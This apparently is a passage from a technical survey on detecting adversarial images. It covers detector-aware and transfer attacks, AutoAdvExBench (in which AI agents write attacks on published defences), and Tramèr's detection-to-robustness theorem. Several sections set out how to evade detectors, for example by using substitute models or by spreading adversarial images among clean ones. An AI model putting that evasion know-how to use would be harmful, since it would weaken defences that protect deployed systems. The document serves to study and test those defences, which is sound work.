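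These results are close to perfect, but they fail two of the checks. Attack success generally fell as the budget grew. In the comparison with other detectors, robust accuracy at 5% FPR rose from 99.2% at a budget of 0.01 to 99.8% at 8/255 (about 0.031). This detector probably recognises larger changes more easily, but a good attack would then have used smaller ones.

The uninformed attack also lowered accuracy more than the informed one in some tests. With one classifier on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 70.24% on clean images to 61.05% under ordinary PGD, which ignores the detector, but only to 68.63% under the orthogonal attack, which takes the detector into account.

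One possible reason is the step size of 0.03, almost half of the 16/255 budget. Such large steps could jump over a narrow range of images that fool both models. In the truck example, an attack that moved in steps of 0.5 would go from 0.5 to 1 and miss every solution. Lapid and colleagues also found that the attack's loss levelled off early at a high value. They interpret this as resilience, but the loss would level off in the same way if the search were stuck. The retrained detectors may well be stronger than the originals, but the tests do not show how much stronger.

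### A verifier from November 2026

*Learning to Verify* trains its detector in a similar way but reports much more modest results. The classifier stays fixed, and a copy of it, the verifier, learns to give the correct label to images designed to fool both. The detector's score is

A(x) = 1 − p(ŷ | x),

where ŷ is the classifier's answer and p is the probability that the verifier gives it. If the classifier answers "frog" and the verifier gives "frog" a probability of 3%, the score is 0.97. The system rejects the image if the score passes the threshold for that class.

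Each training attack takes seven steps and tries to make the classifier give a chosen wrong label, lower the verifier's confidence in the true label, and make the classifier's activations resemble those of clean images from the wrong class. The main tests use 80 steps with a budget of 8/255, and each keeps 1,000 images that fooled the classifier. The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs. The verifier never trained on the CW attack, which has an L2 budget of 3.

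| Dataset | Attack | AUROC | Detection at 1% FPR | Detection at 5% FPR | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 79.1 | 21.5 | 38.8 | 57.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 64.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 95.6 |
| SVHN | PGD | 80.8 | 24.8 | 41.7 | 56.9 |
| SVHN | CW | 71.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 94.5 |
| STL-10 | PGD | 79.9 | 29.0 | 46.9 | 51.3 |
| STL-10 | CW | 87.9 | 47.2 | 62.0 | 37.6 |

Despite an AUROC of 79%, the detector missed more than half of the PGD images on every dataset. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, 100 of them attacks, the CIFAR-10 detector at 1% FPR would catch about 22 attacks and raise 99 false alarms.

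Older types of detector did far worse when the attacker targeted them directly. *Learning to Verify* tested four, based on the classifier's highest probability, an "energy" score calculated from all the logits, a simplified Mahalanobis distance, and a logistic regression on internal activations. On CIFAR-10, their AUROCs ranged from 0.55% to 3.03%, and at least 98% of attacks bypassed them. AUROCs this low mean that nearly every adversarial image looked more normal than a typical clean one. A defender could not fix this by reversing the rule, because an informed attacker would adapt to the reversed rule too.

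Almost all of the verifier's advantage comes from training on detector-aware attacks. Without this training, its AUROC under PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.66% to 0.98%, and the bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. Removing the step that made training images resemble the wrong class internally raised the AUROC to 83.2% and lowered the bypass rate to 51.1%, but it also reduced the verifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

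The gap between PGD and CW is partly due to their different budgets. An L2 distance of 3 on CIFAR-10 is equivalent to changing every value by about 14/255, well above PGD's limit of 8/255. STL-10 photographs are 96 by 96 pixels, so at full size the same distance is spread over nine times as many values, or about 5/255 each. This may be why the verifier did best against CW on STL-10 and worst on the smaller images. A fairer test of whether protection carries over to another norm would adjust the L2 budget for image size.

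The tests also included two other L∞ attacks. One was a version of APGD, and the other started from AutoAttack images and adjusted them to evade the verifier. On CIFAR-10, their bypass rates were within 0.3 percentage points of PGD's. This suggests that the result does not depend on the details of one search method, but all three attacks optimize the same kind of combined objective. The paper reports no selective or orthogonal attack, so the true bypass rate could be higher than 57%.

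In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues wrote that proposed defences either still fall rapidly to adaptive attacks or cover only "a narrow set of attacks". Their own experiments target commercial AI systems that interpret images, not detectors, so this is a judgement on earlier research. The verifier's results from November are consistent with it. Training on detector-aware PGD gave partial protection against similar attacks but almost none against CW on two of the three datasets.

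### Automated detector-aware tests

Carlini co-wrote the 2017 test of ten detectors, the 2020 study of thirteen defences and the 2021 re-test of four detectors. When a few specialists have to design each attack by hand, fewer defences get a proper test. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences.

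Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents could do this work. An agent receives the paper and code for a defence and must write a program that produces adversarial images to defeat it. The benchmark then measures how often the defended system still classifies those images correctly, which is easy to check because it does not matter how the agent found them. The defences include detectors, classifiers trained on adversarial examples, and methods that try to remove an attack from the image.

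To build the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and identified 211 varied defences with public code. They could run the defences from only 46 of those papers, mostly because the rest relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. The 46 papers yielded 51 working implementations, since some papers propose several defences and some defences have more than one version. The benchmark also includes 24 defences from a self-study course, with code rewritten to be easy to analyse.

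An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of those with real research code. The best agent on the real code broke 21% of those defences and 54% of the course versions. Real code is messier and often poorly documented, so success on the course versions was a poor guide to success on published defences. These results date from March 2025. AI agents have improved greatly since then, so the results are weak evidence of what agents could do by the end of 2026.

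Some of the defences already had published attacks, which might have been in a model's training data. Carlini and colleagues doubted that this had inflated the scores, because giving a model the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results. A successful attack in the benchmark does not prove that the original defence is broken, since some implementations are simplified or use poor settings.

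An agent's failure is even weaker evidence, because a 21% success rate means it failed against 79% of the defences, including some that human researchers had already broken. If designers used such agents to test their own detectors, an unsuccessful run would be as ambiguous as any other failed attack. But if an agent found images that the detector missed, anyone could check them.

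## Transfer tests with substitute models

A transfer test measures different things depending on which models the attacker has to replace with substitutes. If the attacker builds images using only a substitute classifier, the test measures whether the detector recognises images made for a different network, while using images that also pass a substitute detector measures how much protection the detector gains from secrecy.

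### Attacks on a substitute classifier and detector

Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half and trained a separate network on each half, both with Grosse and colleagues' extra output class for adversarial images. The attacker had full access to one network and used it to build adversarial images to fool the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with an average L2 distance of 5.3 from the originals.

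That distance is more than twice the 2.26 needed with full access, mostly because transfer attacks need larger changes even without a detector. On two unprotected networks, the same experiment also succeeded 98% of the time at a distance of 5.1, compared with 2.05 with full access. The extra class therefore raised the transfer distance by only 4%. Comparing 5.3 with 2.05 would wrongly attribute the whole increase to the detector. Gong and colleagues' separate network gave the same results.

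Carlini and Wagner tested Metzen and colleagues' detector against an attacker who had the real classifier but not the detector. They trained two detectors, each on a different half of MNIST, and made adversarial images to fool one of them. The other detector missed 84% of the low-confidence adversarial images and 98% of the high-confidence ones, which needed 28% more distortion.

High-confidence images probably transfer better because two detectors trained on different data have slightly different boundaries. Suppose a positive score means a flag, and the real detector's score can differ from the substitute's by up to 0.3. An image that scores −0.1 on the substitute could score as high as 0.2 on the real detector, so it might be caught, whereas an image that scores −0.5 on the substitute would score at most −0.2 and pass. In the combined function G from the 2017 attack, κ controls how far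 below zero the score must be. If the target class has the largest logit, at 10, then κ = 5 requires (D(x) + 1) · 10 to be at most 5, so the detector's output D(x) must be −0.5 or lower.

Hiding most of the training data from the attacker did not make the kernel density detector harder to evade. An attacker with only 5% of the MNIST training images, about 3,000 digits or 300 per class, succeeded with the same distortion as a fully informed attacker. The fully informed attack itself used only 100 randomly chosen training images, to save time. The density is in effect an average over many similar images, so a small sample gives nearly the same value as a large one.

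To test dropout uncertainty, Carlini and Wagner again trained two networks on different data. Images built on one fooled the other 90% of the time, or 98% with 15% more distortion (an average distance of 4.23 instead of 3.68). The fully informed attack already had to work on many versions of the network with different units switched off, and the defender's network behaves much like one more version. Carlini and Wagner interpret the small gap between the informed and transfer attacks as a strength of dropout, because dropout made the informed attack nearly as hard as a transfer attack.

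The distance of 4.23 is also shorter than the 5.1 needed to transfer between two unprotected networks at the same success rate. Attacking many versions at once probably produced images that transfer at a shorter distance, although the two experiments may have used different confidence settings. If the attack method does explain the difference, 5.1 overstates the distance a good transfer attack needs.

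All these figures come from MNIST, including those for the detector that Metzen and colleagues proposed for CIFAR-10. The attacker's substitutes also had the same design as the real models and were trained on images from the same collection. The results show that hiding a detector's parameters gives little protection against an attacker with these advantages, but not how well an attacker would do after guessing the wrong type of detector. The study also did not test a substitute attack on the complete KD+BU, although both of the detector's measurements failed separately.

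### Shallow models as detectors

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023) use "surrogate" for the defender's models. They train simple models, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, to imitate the predictions of a convolutional network. Changes crafted for the network should affect these models differently, so a strong disagreement suggests an attack. The detector checks whether the predicted labels differ, how far apart the predictions are, and whether confidence drops. It combines several simple models, which can take raw pixels, extracted features or the network's activations as input.

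Feldsar and colleagues tested the detector on seven attacks and three image collections, and report that it matched or beat existing detectors such as feature squeezing and MagNet. They also tested it against an adaptive attacker in a grey-box setting. Their example of a grey-box attacker is someone who knows the classifier's architecture but not its weights, and so trains a substitute with the same architecture and attacks that.

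Such an attacker could also train simple models to imitate the substitute classifier, then look for images to which all of them give the same wrong label. These images would have to transfer to both the real classifier and the defender's simple models. A low overall success rate could therefore mean either that the real classifier classified the images correctly, or that it was fooled but the simple models disagreed with it. Only the second outcome is evidence for the detector, so a grey-box test needs to report how often the images fooled the classifier, whether or not the detector caught them.

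### Attacks on a substitute classifier that ignore the detector

Aldahdooh and colleagues generated adversarial images with a substitute classifier and ignored the detector, as *NeuroTrace* does in its SIT attack. For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the substitute had the same design as the real classifier, plus a dropout layer before the last layer. For Tiny-ImageNet, the substitute was a ResNet50V2 and the real classifier was a DenseNet201. The substitute's accuracy on clean Tiny-ImageNet images was 51.7%, compared with about 65% for the real classifier.

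They then ran the images through seven of their eight detectors. The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for images built on the real classifier and on the substitute.

| Attack | KD+BU, real | KD+BU, substitute | LID, real | LID, substitute | Feature squeezing, real | Feature squeezing, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 8 | 35.03 | 50.47 | 53.00 | 49.40 | 29.33 | 42.18 |
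| BIM, ε = 8 | 84.47 | 2.71 | 88.05 | 3.80 | 8.74 | 54.16 |
| BIM, ε = 16 | 99.55 | 0.24 | 98.55 | 1.32 | 0.34 | 22.04 |
| PGD, L∞, ε = 8 | 92.27 | 1.87 | 94.39 | 2.78 | 8.20 | 46.35 |
| PGD, L1, ε = 10 | 9.67 | 18.10 | 48.18 | 25.04 | 70.70 | 52.35 |
| DeepFool | 54.02 | 83.74 | 63.57 | 88.39 | 39.18 | 42.94 |

KD+BU and LID caught most BIM and L∞ PGD images built on the real classifier, but almost none of those built on the substitute, which they flagged only slightly more often than clean images. For BIM at ε = 8, KD+BU flagged 2.71% of the adversarial images and 2.18% of the clean ones, while LID flagged 3.80% and 3.65%. The false positive rates match those in the tests on the real classifier, which suggests that Aldahdooh and colleagues reused the detectors they had trained on images from that classifier.

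KD+BU also did much worse on other datasets. For BIM at ε = 16, its detection rate fell from 93.64% to 15.60% on SVHN and from 85.93% to 11.47% on Tiny-ImageNet. On MNIST, the rate fell from 80.76% to 24.64% at ε = 80 but rose from 58.66% to 78.60% at ε = 32.

Aldahdooh and colleagues explain that transferred images keep a high density and low uncertainty, but this does not explain why the same attacks were so easy to catch when run on the real classifier. BIM and PGD were probably easy to catch there because they keep raising the loss after the label changes, which produces extreme activations that a detector trained on such images can learn to recognise. When the attack runs on a substitute, part of the perturbation depends on peculiarities of that model, so the real classifier makes a milder mistake.

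The linear classifier used earlier shows the effect. Its score, 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 0.7, is 0.2 for the example input, which means "truck". With a budget of 0.12, FGSM on this classifier lowers the score by 0.48, to −0.28. Suppose a substitute has learned a weight of −0.5 for the third value instead of 1. FGSM on the substitute then raises that value when it should lower it, so the real score falls by only 0.24, to −0.04. The label still changes to "frog", but the input ends much closer to the boundary. With a budget of 0.06, the transferred input would score 0.08 and still be classified as "truck".

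The feature squeezing results fit this explanation. Feature squeezing looks for predictions that change easily, and its detection rate on BIM images at ε = 8 rose from 8.74% to 54.16%. That increase of 45 percentage points is too large to come from how the thresholds were calculated, and the false positive rates are the same in both tests. Aldahdooh and colleagues expected unsupervised detectors to give comparable results in both tests and attribute small differences to the threshold calculation. They did not run NIC on the substitute images because it takes too much computation. They expected it to do about as well as before, which the other detectors' results make doubtful.

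These results also affect how to interpret tests in which the attacker has the real classifier but ignores the detector. Such an attacker could also train a substitute, which worked better and required no knowledge of the detector. The high detection rates for KD+BU therefore reflect the attacker's poor choice of method. A detector that catches most images built directly on the classifier may still catch fewer from a weaker attacker who lacks access to it.

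### Transfer rate and detection rate

A transferred image harms the system only if it fools the real classifier and passes the detector. Suppose an attacker builds 1,000 images on a substitute model, 600 of them fool the real classifier, and the detector flags 480 of those 600. The detection rate is 480/600 = 80%, but the rate of undetected success is (600 − 480)/1,000 = 12%. Lorenz and colleagues use the second rate, ASRD, which equals the transfer rate (60%) multiplied by the share of images fooling the real classifier that the detector misses (20%).

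The number of successful attacks depends on how many images transfer from the substitute to the target classifier, as well as on the detection rate. If 900 images transferred and the detector caught 80% of them, 180 attacks would succeed. If 100 transferred and the detector caught only 20%, 80 would succeed, even though the detector did far worse. In the second case, most of the protection would come from the classifier's resistance to the substitute's images.

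Aldahdooh and colleagues measure detection only on successful attacks and do not give the transfer rates. The missing rates matter little when comparing the direct and substitute BIM attacks at ε = 16 on CIFAR-10. The direct attack fooled the classifier on about 99.4% of images and KD+BU missed 0.45% of those, so about 0.4% of images fooled the classifier undetected. KD+BU missed 99.76% of the successful substitute images, so the substitute attack would succeed undetected more often even if only one image in 200 transferred.

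The DeepFool results depend more on the missing figure. DeepFool stops just past the substitute's boundary, so many of its images may fail to cross the real model's. Those that succeed may be the ones it changed most. This would explain why MagNet, which reacts to large changes, caught 89.78% of the successful substitute images, compared with 57.33% of the direct ones. If so, the higher rate applies to a small, unusually visible subset of DeepFool images.

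### The choice of substitute and attack

Transfer rates depend heavily on how closely the substitute resembles the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under the same settings. They generated most of the adversarial images on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The table shows the percentage of images from each of four attacks that fooled ResNet-50 and four other classifiers. Two of the targets, Swin and ViT, are vision transformers.

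| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| BIM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 28.1 | 14.5 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 70.9 | 46.3 |

BIM, which the review calls I-FGSM, fooled the ResNet-50 substitute almost every time but ViT only 7.5% of the time. If a detector missed half of the successful images, about 18% of attacks would succeed undetected on VGG-16 and about 4% on ViT. A benchmark with a ResNet-50 substitute and a ViT target could therefore make a useless detector look adequate.

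The attack that most often fools the substitute may not transfer best. FGSM, which takes a single step, fooled the substitute ResNet-50 only half as often as BIM did, but it fooled the other four classifiers more often. BIM's repeated steps seem to fit the image to details of the substitute that other networks do not share. MI-FGSM reduces this problem by carrying over part of the gradient from earlier steps, which makes the direction of change more stable. GRA, another gradient-based attack, fooled ViT six times as often as BIM did. Wang and colleagues also found that some published methods did worse than established ones when all were run under the same settings.

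The substitute's training also affects how well attacks transfer. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 architectures on adversarial examples and obtained a version of each with ordinary training. Their main comparison used four small architectures as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets, with both kinds of training. They altered 2,000 ImageNet photographs within a budget of 16/255 using MIG, an attack that combines momentum with gradients from progressively brighter versions of the image. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on the altered images, so lower figures mean better transfer.

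| Training of the substitute | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarially trained classifiers correctly labelled 48% of images built on ordinary substitutes, but only 13% of those built on substitutes that were also adversarially trained. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features, which gives them shared weaknesses. The error rates overstate the attack's success because they include photographs that a target would have mislabelled without any attack. The comparison between substitutes is still fair, because the targets and photographs were the same for each.

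A test that used only ordinary substitutes would have made the adversarially trained classifiers look much safer than they were. Neither study measured detection on these images, so multiplying their transfer rates by detection rates from other benchmarks would not be valid. The perturbation budget is also twice the usual 8/255, and many detectors catch larger changes more easily. A detector benchmark would need to measure transfer and detection on the same images, preferably with several substitutes, including an adversarially trained one.

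### USAD and images from other architectures

Zhou and colleagues tested a detector on images from several architectures. Their batch test, USAD (June 2026), compares a batch with clean images in two ways, using features from the layer before the classifier's output.

One comparison measures how spread out the features are. With the similarity formula that Zhou and colleagues use, an image has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the spread is

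V = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of different images).

If clean images have an average similarity of 0.6 and the batch has 0.8, their spreads are 0.4 and 0.2. The statistic is the squared difference, 0.04. It can detect batches that are unusually tight as well as unusually scattered.

The other comparison measures how stable the features are. USAD adds faint random noise to each image 200 times, records how the features vary together, and compares these patterns between the batch and the clean images. The final score combines the results of both comparisons, accounting for how the two results vary together in clean data.

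In the transfer test, the attacker made adversarial CIFAR-10 images using two wide residual networks or a Swin Transformer, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The detector used features from a ResNet-18. Each batch had 50 images, all adversarial. The table gives test power at a target false alarm rate of 5% for USAD and SAMMD, an older test that compares average features.

| Network used to build the images | SAMMD, AutoAttack | SAMMD, PGD | SAMMD, FGSM | USAD, every attack |
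|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (no transfer) | 99.5% | 56.2% | 61.0% | 100% |
| WideResNet-28 | 38.7% | 31.9% | 76.9% | 100% |
| WideResNet-70 | 39.8% | 19.9% | 79.2% | 100% |
| Swin Transformer | 36.5% | 40.3% | 60.0% | 100% |

SAMMD and KD+BU both rely on features of one classifier. SAMMD did much worse on AutoAttack images, and KD+BU on BIM images, when the attack had not targeted that classifier. On FGSM, SAMMD's power hardly fell or even rose, as did KD+BU's detection rate on most FGSM images. The PGD figures call for some caution because Zhou and colleagues elsewhere report a power of 83.2% for SAMMD on ResNet-18 images with the same budget and batch size.

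USAD detected every batch, including those built on the Swin Transformer. Taking the features from a network other than the one under attack may even help. On BIM images built on WideResNet-28, USAD's power was 86.0% with features from WideResNet-28 and 100% with features from ResNet-18.

These results apply to batches that contain only adversarial images. In a test with PGD images built on ResNet-18, USAD's power was 90% when 20 of the 50 images in a batch were adversarial and 35% when 10 were. USAD would probably miss a single transferred image among 49 clean ones. Zhou and colleagues do not report transfer rates, so the table does not show how often the images would have fooled ResNet-18. A flagged batch may contain many images that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

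USAD also did well against an attacker who had the real detector, with a power of 81.8% on batches of 10 images and 100% on batches of 30 or more. But that attack subtracted the detector's score from the classifier's loss without tuning the balance, and the paper's iterative attacks took only five steps. Both are common reasons for a detector-aware attack to fail, so a better attack might lower these figures.

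### Detectors that watch for series of queries

Some detectors look for signs that an attack is being built, rather than for traces in the finished image. Query attacks such as Square Attack and HopSkipJump send the classifier many slightly different versions of one image. A query-history detector stores recent inputs, or compact fingerprints of them, and raises an alarm when too many are nearly identical. It could therefore flag a run of 5,000 near-copies even though each might look normal on its own.

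A transfer attack leaves no series of near-copies in the target's query history, because the target receives only the finished image. Awad and colleagues note that the attacker sends the target no queries while building the images, and Wang and colleagues likewise describe transfer attacks as needing no interaction with the target. A query-history detector should therefore flag a one-shot transfer attack about as often as it flags any ordinary new image. Its detection rate on query attacks doesn't show how well it detects transfer attacks, so a benchmark needs to test those separately.

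An attacker who tries repeatedly loses this advantage. In Carlini's test of AmI, the median image needed 25 attempts. Sending those attempts to the real system would produce a short series of similar images, and whether they raised an alarm would depend on how many near-copies the detector tolerated. An attacker might also query the system to label training data for a substitute, as Biggio and colleagues describe. But those queries can be unrelated photographs, which a detector that looks for near-copies would be unlikely to flag.

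USAD also examines a series of inputs, but it compares their features with those of clean images, not with one another. It can react to many unrelated adversarial images from a transfer attack, which a search for near-copies would miss. An attacker could evade USAD by spreading the adversarial images among enough clean ones.

### Moving a detector to a new classifier

A detector's owner faces a related problem when replacing the classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far propose GraphRectify (October 2026) for this case. The method carries over the graph network that compares signals from different stages of the classifier.

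The method represents each of K stages as a vector, v₁ to v_K, and calculates how strongly each stage should influence the others. The weight between stages i and j is

Aᵢⱼ = (max(0, cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)) + 1[i = j]) / (the same expression summed over all stages in place of j),

where cos is the cosine similarity and 1[i = j] adds 1 when the two stages are the same. Suppose the first stage has a similarity of 0.8 to the second and −0.2 to the third. Its unscaled weights are 2 for itself, 0.8 for the second stage and 0 for the third. Dividing by their sum, 2.8, gives about 0.71, 0.29 and 0. The detector calculates these weights afresh for every image, so an attack can change the connections between stages as well as the signals themselves.

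GraphRectify adapts an existing detector to a new classifier by adding a limited correction to each vector before the unchanged graph network compares them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared this with training a new detector from scratch, using three image collections and five different amounts of training data. GraphRectify had a higher AUROC overall, including when the new classifier was of a different type. Its advantage was clearest with plenty of data, while training from scratch remained competitive with very little. This is somewhat surprising, because reusing an old detector should help most when data is scarce. One possible reason is that a small sample isn't enough for GraphRectify to learn the new vectors and their corrections.

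All four attacks in the evaluation targeted the new classifier and its detector directly, so the evaluation did not measure how well images made using the old pair would work against the new one. A copy of the old system would give an attacker an unusually good substitute, because the new detector uses the same graph network. The copy would probably be a worse substitute if the owner had trained a detector from scratch.

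## A theoretical check on detection claims

A detector may survive an attack because it is good or because the attack is weak, and researchers often cannot tell which from experiments. Tramèr offers a check that needs no attack and converts a detector's reported results into a claim about an ordinary classifier, which researchers can compare with the best classifiers they know how to build.

Tramèr proves that two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10 defences are equivalent, apart from the computing time each defence needs. The first is that a classifier is right on 90% of images under any L∞ change up to 4/255. The second is that a defence that can also reject images reaches 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. Most researchers would have doubted the first claim, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255 when Tramèr was writing. The second would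 have been harder to judge, because many people considered detection an easier task.

### From a detector to a classifier

Let f be a system that labels or rejects each image. It is robust on a truck photograph x at distance ε if it labels x "truck" and gives no altered version within ε a wrong label. The theorem states that anyone who has f can build a classifier g, which never rejects, such that

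robust accuracy of g at ε/2 ≥ robust accuracy with detection of f at ε.

g first runs f on an image x̂, which may have been altered. If f gives a label, g returns the same label. If f rejects x̂, g searches the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and returns the label f gives it. If there is none, g guesses a label.

To see why this works, suppose f is robust on x at distance ε and an attacker changes x into x̂, moving it by at most ε/2. If f accepts x̂, it must label it "truck", because x̂ is within ε of x. If f rejects x̂, the search cannot come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts x. The search may find some other image x′ instead, but the triangle inequality gives

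d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

Since f accepts x′ and is robust on x, it must label x′ "truck" too. So g outputs "truck" for every change to x of size up to ε/2.

A one-dimensional example shows why the distance halves. Suppose the clean truck image is at 0 on a line, and f outputs "truck" up to 2, rejects everything between 2 and 9, and outputs "frog" from 9 onwards. Then f is robust at ε = 8. If an attacker moves the image to 4, f rejects it, and g searches from 0 to 8, where f labels every image it accepts "truck". If the attacker moves the image to 6, a search of the same width runs from 2 to 10 and could return either label.

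Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, which protect messages by allowing only some strings of digits. Suppose a sender repeats each binary digit three times, so that only 000 and 111 are valid. The receiver can detect up to two wrong digits, because it takes three errors to turn one valid string into the other, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid string. In the theorem, clean images correspond to valid strings and the attacker's changes to errors.

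The classifier g is too slow to use because f is normally a neural network, and no efficient method is guaranteed to find an accepted image near x̂. But g needs no training data beyond what f used, so if a shortage of data prevents any classifier from exceeding some robust accuracy at distance ε, it also prevents any detector from exceeding that accuracy at distance 2ε. (Tramèr's text gives this distance as ε/2 in one example, which does not follow from the theorem.) Proofs that robust classification takes too much computation do not carry over to detectors, because g may also take too much computation.

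### From a classifier to a detector

The converse builds a detector from a classifier g that is robust at ε/2. The detector accepts an image only if g gives the same label to every image within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker perturbs a truck image x by at most ε to get x̂, and the detector accepts x̂ as a frog. Then g labels every image within ε/2 of x̂ a frog. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so g also labels it a frog, which means g was not robust on x.

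Tramèr states this result for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a midpoint between two images. One always exists in the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. In L0, which counts changed pixels, no image lies halfway between two images that differ in a single pixel.

The detector also gives up clean accuracy in exchange for robustness, since it rejects every clean image that lies too close to g's decision boundary. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much robust training reduces ordinary accuracy, identifies the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard. This classifier is right on 93.6% of clean images and on 75.28% under attack at 8/255. If its accuracy stayed at 75.28% against every possible attack of that size, the construction would give a detector with a robust accuracy of at least 75.28% at 16/255. The detector's clean accuracy would also be 75.28%, more than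 18 percentage points below the original classifier's.

### Converting a published result

Few papers on detectors report robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr estimates it from more common figures, all taken at the same threshold:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (FPR + missed attacks + clean error).

The system fails on an image if the classifier mislabels the clean version, the detector wrongly rejects it, or an attack fools the classifier and evades the detector. Adding the three rates can count some images more than once, so the true failure rate may be lower than the sum.

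Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported a CIFAR-10 detector that missed at most 19% of detector-aware attacks at an FPR of at most 20%, with an L2 budget of 4. The classifier's clean error was 5%, so the robust accuracy was at least

1 − (20% + 19% + 5%) = 56%.

By the theorem, this implies that a classifier can reach 56% robust accuracy at distance 2, while the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues used a budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could often replace a 4 with a genuine 9, which no detector could distinguish from a clean image.

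Tramèr left out papers that report only an AUROC, which doesn't determine the formula's result. The hypothetical detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 90%, but at their best thresholds the formula gives 80% for A and 90% for B, before subtracting the clean error. For another detector with the same AUROC, it could give as little as 55%.

Other published scores look convertible but leave out false alarms. Yun and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the classifier still labels the image correctly or the detector flags it. If the two events are independent, the share stopped is

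TPR + (1 − TPR) · RA,

where TPR is the detection rate and RA is the classifier's own robust accuracy. A 60% robust classifier with a 90% detection rate scores 96%, but a detector that rejects every image scores 100%. Comparing such a score with a robust classifier requires subtracting at least the images that the system gets wrong when they are clean.

### The survey of 14 detectors

Tramèr converted the results of 14 published detectors into the classifier robustness they implied at half the distance, then compared each with the best classifier available at that distance. For 12 of the detectors, the implied classifier was more robust than any then known. The exceptions were the detectors by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues. The 14 included KD+BU, LID, NIC, feature squeezing, the 2018 Mahalanobis detector and asymmetrical adversarial training. Some detectors were tested on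 more than one dataset, so there were 16 results, and the table shows 12 of them.

| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 (at least) | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| LID | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| KD+BU | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
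| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
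| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which is fair for nine of the 12. For the other three, the margin is only seven percentage points (KD+BU), four (Grosse and colleagues) and two (Yu and colleagues). The real margins may be larger, since the first figure in each row is a lower bound.

A claim well above the record deserves suspicion, but the check can miss serious failures, so a claim near or below the record may also be wrong. KD+BU's margin of seven points is a mild warning, yet in Yu and colleagues' tests a version of it caught at most 9% of detector-aware images at a 10% FPR. Their own detector looked even less suspicious, but Tramèr and others had already broken it in 2020.

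Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats their results as estimates of what the best possible attack could do. Some of the designers may not have meant to claim that much. Feinman and colleagues, for instance, measured KD+BU on images from four attacks. Detecting those images does not by itself imply anything about a robust classifier, because the theorem applies only if the detector would do as well against every change within the budget. For these papers, the survey therefore shows that results on fixed attacks are a poor estimate of worst-case robustness, unless the designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough.

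### The comparison with newer classifiers

Robust classifiers have improved since the survey, so some of the implied results may now be achievable. The Mahalanobis detector's result implied a robust accuracy of 81% at 10/255, when the best classifier had 59%. The leaderboard record in Bunzel's study is 75.28% at 8/255. Accuracy cannot rise when the attacker gets a larger budget, so no classifier on that leaderboard exceeds 75.28% at 10/255. The gap was 22 percentage points at the time of the survey and is still more than 5.

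For asymmetrical adversarial training, the implied accuracy was 90% at an L2 distance of 0.85. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports a best accuracy of 86.06% at a distance of 0.5, and accuracy must be lower at 0.85. Neither study gives accuracy at the distances needed to repeat the comparisons for KD+BU (1.35) or for Raghuram and colleagues on CIFAR-10 (2).

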